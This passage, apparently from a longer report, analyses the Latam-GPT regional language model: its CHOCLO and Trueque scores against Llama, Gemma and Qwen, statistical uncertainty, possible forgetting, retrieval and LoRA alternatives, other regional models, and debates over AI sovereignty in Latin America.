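LatamQA is multiple choice, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25%, but it gets almost nothing on CHOCLO, where it has to write its own answer. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026) points out that multiple choice also lets a model succeed by ruling out wrong options. Scores on CHOCLO are therefore much lower than on LatamQA, and the two are not directly comparable.

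Written answers are harder to mark. CHOCLO's own method combines the number of words an answer shares with the reference, their similarity in meaning as measured by another model, and the verdict of an LLM judge. Each measure can fail. If the reference is "Vicuña", the correct answer "She was born in the Elqui Valley town of Vicuña" shares only one word with it, and the wrong answer "La Serena" is close in meaning because it is a city in the same region.

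Araujo used only the judge, which rated each answer as equivalent to the reference or not. His scores are the percentages of answers rated equivalent, so they aren't official CHOCLO scores.

### Results on questions about the region

Araujo compared Latam-GPT with three other models tuned to follow instructions: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini judged all the answers, so none of the four graded its own.

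| Percentage judged correct | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO, all questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| CHOCLO, easy | 59.8 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 45.1 |
| CHOCLO, intermediate | 33.9 | 32.3 | 24.3 | 20.7 |
| CHOCLO, hard | 24.9 | 23.6 | 21.3 | 15.6 |
| Trueque, trial version | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |

Latam-GPT came first on CHOCLO at every level of difficulty. In *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)*, Araujo attributes this to the regional corpus and argues that facts about Chilean dishes or Peruvian traditions were never in the training data of Gemma and Qwen.

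This explanation accounts for only a small part of the result. Llama had none of CENIA's training and still beat Gemma by 6.3 points, so over three quarters of Latam-GPT's 8.2-point lead over Gemma was already present in Meta's model. Size is a more likely reason, because a model with 70 billion parameters can store more isolated facts than one with 31 billion. The facts in CHOCLO also come from a public database that any developer can use for training, and many are probably on Wikipedia.

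Latam-GPT's lead of only 1.9 points over Llama is a better measure of what CENIA added. The comparison is still imperfect because Meta and CENIA tuned their models on different examples, and some of the difference may come from how the two models phrase an answer or how readily they guess. To isolate the effect of the regional text, someone would have to give Meta's base model the same fine-tuning as Latam-GPT, without the continued pretraining.

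Latam-GPT's lead over Llama was also largest on the easy questions, at 2.7 points, and smallest on the hard ones, at 1.3. This is the opposite of what one might expect from a corpus meant to teach facts that are rare elsewhere. Extra text would help less with the hard questions if they were hard because of their wording or because they combined several facts.

On Trueque, Gemma beat Latam-GPT by 12.8 points with less than half the parameters. Araujo suggests that a stronger general model can do better on Trueque's broader questions. Gemma may also have learned about more recent events, and may be better at understanding casually worded questions. Whatever the reason, a developer who wants to answer ordinary people's questions about Latin America has better evidence for choosing Gemma.

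### How much of the lead could be chance

A model might do well on a particular set of questions by luck. The standard error estimates how much a score would typically vary if the team had drawn a different set of the same kind. For the difference between two models with scores *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions, a simple formula is

SE = √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*]

For CHOCLO, this gives a standard error of √[(0.395 × 0.605 + 0.376 × 0.624)/104,847] = 0.0021, or 0.21 percentage points. The 1.9-point lead is about nine times as large, so it almost certainly isn't due to chance in the choice of questions. For Trueque, the standard error is 3.2 points, larger than Latam-GPT's 2.6-point lead over Llama.

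The formula treats the two models' results as unrelated, although both answered the same questions. A more precise calculation uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On Trueque, Latam-GPT got 271 right and Llama 258, a difference of 13. If *d* is the number of questions that only one model got right, the standard error of the difference is about √*d* questions. If *d* is 101, for example, the standard error is about 10 questions, and the lead is 1.3 standard errors. The lead would pass the usual threshold of about two standard errors only if *d* were 43 or fewer of the 500 questions. The actual number is probably higher, because many of the models' weights changed in different ways after the shared base model.

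CHOCLO's set of 104,847 questions may provide less evidence than it seems to. If there are three questions about each item, a model that knows a lot about Gabriela Mistral may get all three questions about her right. In the worst case, the three results would always be the same, and the benchmark would be only as informative as 34,949 questions. The standard error would then be 0.37 points, and the lead would still be over five times as large.

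Gemma's lead on Trueque is also very unlikely to be chance. It is about four standard errors, even with only 500 questions.

### Judge errors and overlap with the training text

Adding questions doesn't correct for a judge whose error rates differ between the two models. Suppose Llama and Latam-GPT both answered 36.2% of the questions correctly, and the judge accepted 95% of each model's correct answers. If it accepted 5% of Llama's wrong answers but 8% of Latam-GPT's, the scores would be 37.6% and 39.5%, matching Araujo's.

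The judge could make such a mistake if one model gave vaguer answers or listed several possibilities. There is no evidence that either model did, but the lead is small enough for such mistakes to matter. To tell an error rate of 5% from one of 8%, people would have to check more than 500 wrong answers from each model, which would take someone who knows the region a few days.

The benchmark may also overlap with the training text. CENIA made both, and the last phase of Florez's training recipe included question-and-answer material. If the team generated some of this material from the same Wikidata network, Latam-GPT may have been trained on questions very like those in CHOCLO. The roughly 95,000 questions missing from the released benchmark would be an obvious source, although nothing in the slides suggests that the team trained on them.

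Large-scale copying of CHOCLO questions into the training data is unlikely, because a 70B model that had repeatedly read them with their answers should get far more than 39.5% right. But Latam-GPT leads Llama by only about 2,000 questions, and a much smaller overlap could produce that lead.

Latam-GPT's score would be inflated if its training corpus shared wording with CHOCLO's questions. Sharing facts is fair, since the training was meant to teach the model things like where Gabriela Mistral was born. CENIA could search the corpus for the questions, but outsiders can't do this until it releases the text. They could instead reword a few thousand questions and see whether Latam-GPT keeps its lead.

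### What a gain of 1.9 points is worth

A user who asked 50 questions like those in CHOCLO would get about one more correct answer from Latam-GPT than from Llama, a difference few users would notice. With either model, about 30 of the answers would be wrong or missing, so a museum or tourist board would have to check such facts before relying on them.

If most of the 2,000 extra correct answers were about, say, Bolivia and Paraguay, Latam-GPT could be a clear improvement for people there. Araujo reports results by level of difficulty, not by country or subject. He could easily break them down by country using the answers he has already collected, if CHOCLO labels each question with its country.

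The 1.9-point gain is also a net figure. Latam-GPT may have learned the answers to 10% of the questions and lost the answers to 8%, or learned 2% and lost none. In the first case, better training could help the model retain much more of what it learns. In the second, the model learned little from the corpus that CHOCLO tests.

CHOCLO may also miss the most distinctive part of the corpus. Partners supplied documents such as court rulings and library records, which contain many facts missing from Wikidata. A model could learn a great deal from them without improving its CHOCLO score. Poulenard and colleagues warn of a related gap in LatamQA. The 5,848 articles they used include 1,306 on music but only 140 on crafts, and knowledge that people pass on orally is scarce. A few hundred questions written from the partners' documents would test CENIA's main argument more directly.

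### General tests in Spanish

Araujo also wanted to know what the model had lost. He found no widely agreed set of Spanish tests and chose four himself, although *La Leaderboard* had publicly ranked models on varieties of Spanish since 2025.

MMLU-ProX is the Spanish version of a harder successor to MMLU, usually with ten options per question instead of four. In MGSM, the models had to solve school mathematics problems step by step in Spanish. In EQ-Bench, a model reads a dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels certain emotions. HeadQA uses questions from Spanish exams for medical and other health professionals.

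| Test | Questions | Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
| HeadQA | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |

The most worrying result is on MMLU-ProX, where Latam-GPT scored 15.7 points below Llama, a gap of about 24 standard errors, and made 41% more mistakes. On MGSM, it was 10 points behind, or about three standard errors, so some real loss in mathematics is very likely, but its size is uncertain. EQ-Bench doesn't mark answers simply as right or wrong, so calculating its standard error would require the individual results.

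HeadQA, the apparent exception, is weak evidence that Latam-GPT kept its medical knowledge. Qwen beat Llama by 16 points on MMLU-ProX but by less than two on HeadQA, so the test, as Araujo ran it, hardly separates strong models from weaker ones. Gemma scored 21% on HeadQA, which is worse than guessing. Araujo ran Gemma three times with nearly the same result and concluded that the fault was almost certainly in the testing, not the model.

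Gemma and Qwen can also work through a problem at length before they answer. Araujo switched this feature off, so their lead in mathematics and science would probably be larger in normal use.

For most uses in schools, these results matter more than the gain on CHOCLO. A pupil in Temuco who needs help with chemistry would be better off with Llama than with Latam-GPT, and better still with Gemma.

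### Why Latam-GPT scored lower than Llama

The age of Latam-GPT's base model helps to explain its gap with newer models. On MMLU-ProX, Latam-GPT was 37 points behind Gemma, and Llama was 21 points behind. The base model's age explains none of the gap between Latam-GPT and Llama, because both started from the same Llama 3.1 70B.

Araujo mainly suspects catastrophic forgetting, which the team had seen in its own trials. He argues that fine-tuning is unlikely to explain a 16-point deficit, since Llama's scores on the original MMLU rose slightly with tuning.

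The original MMLU is a poor guide here, though. On MMLU-Pro, the English version of the test that Araujo used, Meta reported 53.8% for its base model and 66.4% for the tuned one. The tuned model scored almost 13 points higher, probably because tuning taught it to reason step by step. If CENIA's fine-tuning gave Latam-GPT none of that gain, the model could score about 13 points below Meta's tuned Llama without having forgotten anything. Assuming tuning has a similar effect in Spanish, forgetting would then have to account for only about three points of the gap.

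This makes weak fine-tuning at least as plausible an explanation as forgetting. Weak fine-tuning would also fit the MGSM results, since tuning data often includes mathematics problems with worked solutions. Both causes probably contributed, because the team's trial showed that its training could damage general knowledge.

Araujo's first post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, made forgetting look more certain than it was. He labelled the Llama scores as the base model's and concluded that Latam-GPT had become worse than the model it came from. In a later post, he gives the same scores but explains that they belong to Meta's tuned version. No one has yet published a comparison of Latam-GPT with the base model on these tests.

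Some of the problem may come from the format of prompts and answers. The user's report of a repeated "assistant" suggests that Latam-GPT is sensitive to this format. Araujo also doesn't say whether he tested the files from before or after the 8 June update listed on the model's Hugging Face page.

The scores fit a format problem fairly well. Latam-GPT was behind Llama on MMLU-ProX, MGSM and EQ-Bench, where a model has to write its answer in a form that the testing software can recognise. It was level or ahead on CHOCLO and Trueque, where the judge accepts any clear wording, and level on HeadQA, where the software normally compares the probabilities of the options and the model doesn't have to write anything.

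But the tests on which Latam-GPT did badly also require more reasoning, so forgetting or weak fine-tuning would produce much the same pattern. Format errors would also have to be very common to explain all of the poor results. If Latam-GPT knew as much as Llama, such errors would have to spoil a quarter of its MMLU-ProX answers and 11% of its MGSM answers. Reading a hundred of the failed answers would show whether this happened.

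### What the unreleased weights would show

Researchers could separate these causes much more easily if they had the model's weights from after continued pretraining but before fine-tuning. They could give this intermediate version and Meta's base model the same Spanish tests, with the same worked examples and no conversation format. If the intermediate version scored far lower, continued pretraining would be the cause. If the two scored about the same, the loss must have come from the fine-tuning or from the way Araujo ran the finished model.

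A second comparison, between the intermediate and released versions, would show how much the fine-tuning helped or harmed. Ideally, it would score both the written answers and the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options. If only the written answers scored low, that would suggest a problem with the answer format, while low scores on both would suggest lost knowledge.

The same comparison would be useful for the regional results. If the intermediate version answered many more CHOCLO questions correctly than the released one, CENIA could recover those answers by repeating the fine-tuning, which takes far less computation than repeating the continued pretraining.

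Outsiders can already compare Meta's base model with the released Latam-GPT using the probabilities each assigns to the answer options, which would reduce the effect of answer format. But they couldn't tell which of CENIA's two training stages had caused any remaining drop in scores.

### CENIA's own comparison and later tests

Florez's slides include a comparison by the Latam-GPT team with models ranging from 20 billion to one trillion parameters. It directly follows two slides on Trueque, so it probably uses that benchmark. The chart shows a score of 0.51, but the slides don't show how the team ran or graded the test. According to a footnote, the team used the largest model from families such as Gemma 3, so the comparison probably doesn't include Gemma 4, the newer model that beat Latam-GPT on Trueque in Araujo's evaluation.

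Another slide lists "9%-16% Avg. Accuracy on tasks like MMLU, HellaSwag" among the features of continued pretraining. The figure appears next to other benefits of the method, so it is most likely an improvement the team hoped for or had seen reported elsewhere. Araujo's MMLU-ProX result and the team's own trial both showed declines.

Karmim and colleagues thank the Latam-GPT team for sharing results, so they may have had a score for the model as early as March 2026, but they did not publish one. Poulenard and colleagues used LatamQA again in September, three months after the release, and tested only a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. One of the three authors is affiliated with CENIA. They argue that continued pretraining does not close the gap in cultural knowledge because it causes forgetting, but they cite other research for this and did not test Latam-GPT.

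Araujo's scores therefore appear to be the only detailed public results for the finished model. They come from single runs, except Gemma's on HeadQA. Repeating the runs would probably change the CHOCLO scores little, because that benchmark has so many questions, but could move the Trueque and MGSM scores by a point or two.

### What nobody has measured

Araujo tested everything in Spanish, so there are no scores for Portuguese, the language of nearly a third of the region's people. The model could easily be better or worse in Portuguese, depending on how much Brazilian text was in the final corpus and how many of the tuning examples were in Portuguese. No one has published English results either, and forgetting might be more severe in English because most of the new text was in other languages.

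Regional vocabulary is another gap in the testing. Latam-GPT's developers wanted it to use the words that Chileans and Peruvians use, but CHOCLO mostly tests facts, and a model can answer factual questions in the Spanish of Madrid. Kawasaki's word test would suit Latam-GPT well because other models did so badly on Chilean vocabulary that even a modest improvement should be visible.

Latam-GPT also has no published scores for bias or safety. The team acknowledges in the model card that the model may reproduce biases from its training text and perform differently across countries, but gives no measurements. To measure bias, researchers could repeat the job-advice experiment from Salinas and colleagues on Latam-GPT and Llama, changing only the nationality in each prompt. To measure safety, they could count how often each model refuses dangerous requests and harmless ones in Spanish and Portuguese.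 A school or ministry should ask for the safety test first, because Latam-GPT did not inherit Meta's safety training.

The CHOCLO scores also don't show whether Latam-GPT's failures were responses like "I'm not sure" or made-up answers stated with complete confidence. A pupil who reads "I'm not sure" can look for the answer elsewhere, but will probably write down a false date for the siege of Chillán if the model gives one.

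## Other ways to give a language model regional knowledge

Continued pretraining changed all of Llama's 70 billion weights and gave Latam-GPT about two more correct answers per hundred on CHOCLO. Other methods require less training. A developer can leave the weights unchanged and supply relevant documents with each question, or train a small add-on with less than 1% as many weights. Research groups in Spain, Portugal, Brazil, Singapore and Chile have also chosen different models to start from.

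### Whether the data will outlast the model

Araujo, who ran the benchmarks, asks in *Local Knowledge at a Price* whether Latin America needs to train a model or to curate data. He argues that newer models will surpass Latam-GPT within months, while the corpus and a benchmark like CHOCLO will remain useful. He cites a count of five leading open-weight models released in a single month of 2026. Developers could train any of them, or their successors, on the same Latin American text.

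He is right about the weights, since Gemma 4 already beat Latam-GPT on most of his tests when Latam-GPT came out. His case for the data depends on CENIA releasing the corpus, because nobody else can train on it until then. High scores on CHOCLO may also mean less over time, because its questions are now public and other developers may train on them, deliberately or not.

A middle course is to keep the data and repeat the training whenever a better base model appears, as Singapore's SEA-LION programme does. *SEA-LION-v4.8* reports training a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model on 150 billion tokens in 114 hours with 32 H200 chips. That is about 3,700 chip-hours, which would cost about $15,000 at the $4 an hour implied by Florez's estimate for Latam-GPT. Training a 120-billion-parameter model on 33.5 billion tokens took 187 hours, which would cost about $24,000 at the same rate.

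These models take little computation to train because they use only some of their weights for each token, 3 billion in the smaller one and 12 billion in the larger. If CENIA used the larger one as its next base, training on 300 billion tokens would take about a sixth of the computation it needed for Llama.

On a test of Southeast Asian languages, the smaller model scored 51.6, compared with 46.1 for Nvidia's own tuned version, and the larger scored 63.4, compared with 49.3. Some of that gain comes from SEA-LION's fine-tuning, which was much more elaborate than CENIA's appears to have been. But at these prices, CENIA could replace a regional model every year and reuse the text. The data would then be the more valuable asset, as Araujo says, but CENIA wouldn't have to give up on models.

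### What a data-only project would give up

One reply to Araujo is that training a model builds local skill. At the launch, President Boric predicted greater scientific specialisation, better infrastructure and new collaboration networks, according to Marca Chile. Engineers who have run a job on hundreds of chips can run the next one more easily, and they wouldn't learn that from cleaning documents. The benefit lasts only if they stay, though, and Brookings warns that most countries lose their best AI researchers to better-paid jobs in richer ones. Engineers could also learn many of the same skills from smaller training runs, for less money.

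Another reply is that documents are useless without a capable model to read them, and a US company could raise the price of its online service or withdraw the model a ministry relies on. But the ministry could avoid most of this risk by running Gemma on its own servers, so the argument supports open weights in general and Latam-GPT only weakly.

The strongest reply is that some knowledge of language is very hard to look up. Searching documents works for a fact like the date of a siege, but it isn't a practical way to work out how a Chilean would phrase every sentence.

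A test from Portugal, described in the *AMALIA Technical Report*, supports this. Researchers told models to answer 200 conversations in European Portuguese, and a language model judged how closely the answers kept to that variety. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8 out of 100 and Qwen 3 8B scored 18.9, because both drifted into Brazilian Portuguese. AMALIA, which had extra training on text from Portugal, scored 95.9.

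Gemma 3 12B also reached 88.3 without that training. In a separate test, models had to complete 70 sentences with either a European or a Brazilian word, and Gemma chose the European one only 21.4% of the time. It can apparently write European Portuguese when told to but doesn't by default, which a developer can fix with one line of instructions.

Instructions may not be enough for Chilean vocabulary. Kawasaki told every model which country it came from, and all ten still did very badly on Chilean words. A developer could supply a word list with each question, but a list won't teach a model when a word sounds rude or old-fashioned. Further training is more promising. A University of Chile thesis, *Adaptación de LLM-as-a-Judge y creación de recursos* (2025), proposes a way to test the result with native speakers.

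### How retrieval works

Retrieval suits facts better. Suppose a pupil asks, "Which city did the Chilean patriots besiege in 1813?" The system has a store of documents about Chilean history and goes through these steps:

1. Before anyone asks anything, software splits the documents into overlapping passages. With passages of 512 tokens and an overlap of 64, a 1,000-token article becomes three passages.
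2. A small model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of about a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The same model turns the pupil's question into a list.
4. The software compares the question with every passage and picks the closest few, typically five.
5. It puts those passages in front of the question and sends everything to the language model, which writes the answer.

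The usual measure of closeness in step 4 is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *d*, it is

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*)/(|*q*| |*d*|)

If each list had only two numbers, the question might be (0.6, 0.8), a passage on the siege (0.8, 0.6) and a passage on Chillán's sausages (1, 0). All three have length 1 as vectors, so the siege passage scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The sausage passage scores 0.6, so the software picks the siege passage.

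The language model no longer needs to have facts about Chillán stored in its weights. It only has to process the passage correctly, and the pupil can see where the answer came from. If a library withdraws its permission, CENIA can delete the document from the store, whereas it is hard to remove a document's content from a model's weights. An Indigenous community could withdraw its stories in the same way.

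Retrieval fails when the document store lacks the answer or the software picks the wrong passage. An ordinary web search would return the foreign news sources that Kerche and colleagues found, so a good store needs the kind of regional documents that CENIA's partners supplied.

### The LatamQA experiment

In September 2026, Poulenard and colleagues tested retrieval on LatamQA, the multiple-choice test built from Wikipedia. They used 5,848 Spanish-language articles, with one question each, and a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, that could not answer most of the questions without retrieval.

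They compared ordinary retrieval with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as short links such as "Gabriela Mistral – born in – Vicuña". A language model extracted these links from the articles. For each question, their main method picks a connected group of relevant links, and a trained encoder compresses the group into a signal that the language model receives alongside the text.

| What Qwen received with the question | Correct answers | Errors removed |
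|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.2% | |
| Separate links, as text | 75.6% | 39% |
| Connected links, through the trained encoder | 89.7% | 74% |
| The same, from a graph built with hints from the test | 91.4% | 78% |
| Passages of text (ordinary retrieval) | 93.4% | 83% |

The paper's abstract gives 72% for the main graph method, but its conclusion and scores give 74%. The 78% figure is too optimistic for practical use, because a developer won't know users' questions when building the graph.

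Ordinary retrieval did best overall, most likely because the extraction step loses information. The graph did better on food, with 93.0% against 87.4%. It also used less text, averaging 875 tokens per question instead of 2,814. This saves little money. Even for a 70B model, reading 2,814 extra tokens takes about a second on one H200, which costs roughly a tenth of a cent.

The graph method also had an advantage, because its encoder trained on other LatamQA questions and may have learned something about the test as well as the graph. When the researchers removed the encoder and supplied the connected links as text, accuracy fell to 73.1%. The encoder transferred well to Portuguese, reaching 91.2% on literature questions without further training, though ordinary retrieval reached 93.2%.

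All these scores come from favourable conditions. The store contained the article each question was based on, and the software searched only articles on the right theme. The software also included the four answer options in each search, so the correct answer helped it find the passage, whereas a pupil typing a question would not supply any options.

For these reasons, and because LatamQA is multiple choice, its figures are not comparable with Latam-GPT's CHOCLO score. A direct comparison would make a three-billion-parameter Qwen with no documents, at 60.2%, appear to have far more knowledge of Latin America than Latam-GPT, at 39.5%.

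A fair test would give Latam-GPT, Llama and Gemma the same CHOCLO questions, with and without the same document store. Gemma got 68.7% of them wrong. With documents, it would match Latam-GPT's score without them if retrieval corrected only about one in eight of those errors and spoiled no correct answers, which seems easily achievable. Latam-GPT could use the store too, so the test would also show whether its extra training still helps when every model can look things up.

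### Small adapters

A developer can change how a model writes by training an adapter. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to some of the model's tables of weights. Brookings compares LoRA to adjusting a radio's equaliser.

One table in each of Llama 3.1 70B's attention layers has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. It turns a list of numbers *x* into a new list, *Wx*. LoRA adds two thin tables, *A* and *B*:

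*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*

*A* reduces the 8,192 numbers in *x* to a few, say 16, and *B* expands those 16 back to 8,192. The number in the middle is called the rank. The weights to train are

- in the full table, 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864
- in the adapter, 16 × 8,192 + 8,192 × 16 = 262,144

The adapter is 256 times smaller. Rank-16 adapters on all the main tables in Llama's 80 layers would add about 207 million trainable weights, equal to 0.3% of the model. Training would then need gradients and running averages only for those weights. This cuts the memory required from 1.12 terabytes to about 143 gigabytes, plus room for intermediate results, so two H200s could handle it.

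The finished adapter takes up about 0.4 gigabytes. A hosting company could keep one copy of the model and 20 national adapters in roughly 150 gigabytes, while 20 full copies would need 2.8 terabytes. Switching an adapter off restores the original model exactly, so any forgetting it caused can be undone.

Brookings describes possible adapters for slang, such as Argentina's *pibe*, Brazil's *cara* and Chile's *cabro*, and for national routines such as Argentine tax filings. Adapters suit slang because a preference for local words recurs across many sentences. They are less suited to tax rules because the rules change, and a developer can update a document much faster than an adapter.

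Adapters are also a poor way to add thousands of unrelated facts. In a rank-16 adapter, each correction passes through only 16 numbers, which leaves little room to treat every Peruvian dish and Bolivian town differently. A higher rank helps, but rank 256 needs 16 times as many weights. Poulenard and colleagues cite research in which retrieval supplied new knowledge better than fine-tuning did.

An adapter can't fix a tokenizer that splits Quechua badly, and it can't be moved to a different base model. Spain's ALIA-40b, like Llama, represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, but the numbers mean different things in the two models, so a Chilean adapter for Llama would have to be retrained for ALIA-40b.

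### How other regional models compare

The table lists six models, what their developers started with, and what they added. The results come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Model | Starting point | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | 297 billion tokens | 1.9 points above Meta's tuned Llama on CHOCLO, 15.7 below on MMLU-ProX |
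| Latxa 70B (Basque Country) | Llama 3.1 70B, tuned version | Basque news, encyclopedias and blogs | Basque proficiency questions: 73.3%, against 43.6% for Llama |
| ALIA-40b (Spain) | Random weights | 9.37 trillion tokens in 35 European languages, plus code | A 40B base model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| AMALIA (Portugal) | EuroLLM-9B, with its last pretraining phase redone | About 107 billion tokens, including 5.8 billion from Portugal's web archive | European Portuguese test: 95.9, against 70.5 for EuroLLM |
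| GAIA (Brazil) | Gemma 3 4B | About 13 billion tokens | Better results on Brazilian tests, without published scores |
| PatagonIA (Chile) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 82.0% on LatamQA for Spanish-speaking Latin America |

Latxa is the model most similar to Latam-GPT. The model card for *Latxa-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-v2*, built by the Basque research centre HiTZ, shows a gain over Llama of 30 points on language proficiency but less than two on a reading test where Llama already scored 89%. CENIA could not have expected gains that large in Spanish. The tests are all in Basque, so they can't show whether Latxa got worse in other languages.

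CENIA should consider starting from Meta's tuned Llama, as HiTZ did. In the research behind HiTZ's model, this worked better than starting from the base version, which CENIA used. However, Latam-GPT's much longer training might have erased more of Meta's tuning.

GAIA's developers found another way around the problem. Google DeepMind's *Introducing GAIA, a Brazilian Portuguese Gemma 3 model* reports that they used "instruction residuals" in place of ordinary fine-tuning. The method takes the difference between a company's tuned and base weights and adds it to the newly trained base:

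new tuned weight = new base weight + (original tuned weight − original base weight)

If a weight is 0.030 in Meta's base model, 0.034 in Meta's tuned model and 0.027 after CENIA's pretraining, the method adds the 0.004 difference between Meta's two models to CENIA's weight, giving 0.031. This requires no further training, and CENIA has all three sets of weights, so it could try the method in an afternoon and run Araujo's tests again.

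AMALIA's developers could reuse 40 billion tokens of EuroLLM's training mixture, an advantage Latam-GPT's developers lacked because Meta keeps Llama's data private. AMALIA scored higher than EuroLLM on a Portuguese version of MMLU, 58.8% against 52.7%, so it shows no sign of the losses seen in Latam-GPT. It still scored lower than newer general models on Portuguese school exams, with 68.4% against 82.8% for Qwen 3 8B.

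Spain's approach gives its developers the most control but costs the most. The figures in the *ALIA-40b Model Card* imply that training took about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 18 times as many as Latam-GPT's continued pretraining. At Florez's price for adapting Llama, that would cost around $6.5 million. Spain also had a public supercomputer, where the team could use up to 2,048 chips at once.

PatagonIA is the hardest to judge. Universidad de los Andes' *PatagonIA* (2025) describes it as a family of models for text, scanned documents and Chilean speech, built by the Chilean institute ISCI and the Brazilian company WideLabs with support from Oracle and Nvidia. Oracle supplied data centres in Chile, so sensitive documents can stay in the country. A customer-service company might value a speech model, which Latam-GPT lacks, more than a few points on a test of facts.

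### Whether Latam-GPT was the first

These models also make it possible to check the claim, made from the start, that Latam-GPT was Latin America's first model. Marca Chile announced the region's "first artificial intelligence model". Latin America Reports called it the first large language model developed in the region, and TeleSemana was still calling it the region's first in October 2026.

*Cabrita* (Larcher, Piau and colleagues, 2023) describes a Brazilian model made in the same basic way as Latam-GPT. The team took OpenLLaMA 3B, an open reproduction of Meta's first Llama, and continued its pretraining on seven billion Portuguese tokens. They also extended the tokenizer, which cut the number of tokens in a Portuguese text by more than 35%. The paper cites Sabiá, an earlier set of Portuguese models, as its inspiration.

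Others followed before Latam-GPT's release. *Curió-Edu 7B* (2025) describes training Llama 2 7B on 100 billion Portuguese tokens, a third as many as CENIA used. WideLabs had built Amazonia IA, which BNamericas' *The AI company building large models for LatAm governments* calls Brazil's first model natively in Portuguese. In November 2025, about ten weeks before the ceremony in Santiago, Universidad de los Andes published an account of PatagonIA that calls it the first sovereign platform trained entirely in Chile.

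IntelliNews described Latam-GPT more narrowly, as the first open-source model designed specifically for Latin America. This is defensible if "open-source" is changed to "open-weight", because the earlier models served one country or one language and none involved institutions from 15 countries. Latam-GPT is also far larger than Cabrita or Curió.

Cabrita also showed signs of forgetting after its Portuguese training, a warning for CENIA that a Brazilian team had published almost three years before Latam-GPT came out. The model scored 59% on an English science test and 41% on HellaSwag, where OpenLLaMA had scored 69% and 49%. The OpenLLaMA scores came from a different testing script, so the exact losses are uncertain.

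## Does Latam-GPT make Latin America less dependent?

Latam-GPT was supposed to make the region less dependent on foreign technology companies, but so far it has done so only slightly. A ministry can run the model without fear that a company will switch it off, but the same is true of Gemma or Meta's Llama. The next version will again need foreign chips and probably a foreign base model. The region has, however, gained a large collection of its own text and a team with experience training a 70B model.

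### The case for a regional model

President Boric was making a claim about power when he spoke of being at the table and not on the menu. He also called the region an "active and sovereign player in the economy of the future", according to SpaceDaily.

CENIA's leaders gave more specific reasons. In a WIRED interview that Rivero quotes, Álvaro Soto said that if someone asked a foreign model for an example to use in a Latin American classroom, it would probably produce one about George Washington. He didn't want the region to wait until foreign companies found time to ask what it needed. He also compared the region's academics to people who want to study magnetic resonance imaging but have no scanner. Rodrigo Durán argues that a region can't regulate what it doesn't understand. Omar Florez asks who decides what a model outputs, what it costs and what it stops offering.

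Florez's question is the most useful of these because its answer depends on the kind of model. For a ChatGPT subscriber, OpenAI decides how the model responds, what it costs and whether it stays available. With Latam-GPT, Meta and CENIA shaped the model's responses, the owner of the hardware sets most of the cost, and nobody can withdraw a copy that the user already has.

Durán's argument is weaker than it sounds, because Chile's aviation authority regulates aircraft that Boeing and Airbus build abroad. But the authority needs engineers who know how planes work, and training a language model is one way to develop engineers who know how AI works.

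Soto's scanner is a fair comparison, but academics can experiment on any open-weight model. Latam-GPT would offer them more than Llama if they could also study how CENIA made it, and for that they need the missing code, catalogue and intermediate weights.

### Four aims under one word

AI sovereignty has no agreed definition, as Tech Policy Press' *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America* points out in an analysis of Latam-GPT. Brookings defines it as a country's or region's ability to control its AI systems so that they fit its interests, laws, culture and security needs. Speeches about Latam-GPT usually combine at least four aims, and a policy can achieve one without advancing the others.

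**Cultural representation** doesn't require a regional model. If Google's next Gemma used Chilean vocabulary correctly, a pupil in Temuco would benefit as much as from a CENIA model that did the same. CENIA could help Google by publishing its corpus. Either way, progress will be slow, and CENIA's general manager expects that representing the region's full diversity will take at least a decade, according to Brookings.

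**Local skill** does require people in the region to do the work. Rivero considers such skill the project's most likely benefit. He credits the project with research networks in 15 countries, practical training for hundreds of technologists, and new computing centres, though the one in Arica still seems unfinished. The engineering experience is probably concentrated in Santiago, because most partners elsewhere supplied text or expertise and did not train the model.

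**Control of public services** depends on whether a ministry can keep its data private, keep the service running and change supplier. Open weights help with all three, whether they come from CENIA or from Google.

**Economic return** is the hardest aim to connect to the model. Suppose a Chilean company runs an airline's customer-service bot on Latam-GPT. The company pays around $70,000 a year to rent chips, probably from a US cloud company. Meta and CENIA receive nothing, since the licence is free. The money that stays in Chile is mainly the company's salaries and profit, which could also come from a bot built on Gemma or on OpenAI's models. The OpenAI option would send somewhat more money abroad, because the price also has to cover OpenAI's research and any profit.

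### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Who controls it | What a replacement would require |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, and the US government through export licences | A supplier that does not exist in the region |
| Cloud | Amazon for the main training, Microsoft for some of the hosting | Another provider, or servers in the region |
| Base weights | Meta, through its licence | Another base model and a repeat of the training |
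| Training text | CENIA and its partners, within the limits of copyright | Nothing, though CENIA would need permission to publish some of it |
| Fine-tuning | CENIA | Nothing |
| Applications | Whoever builds them | Nothing |

Latin American institutions control the layers in the lower half of the table. These layers cost the least and give a country most of its influence over how a model behaves. A ministry that writes its own fine-tuning examples can make the model use its country's vocabulary and refuse requests that the country's laws prohibit.

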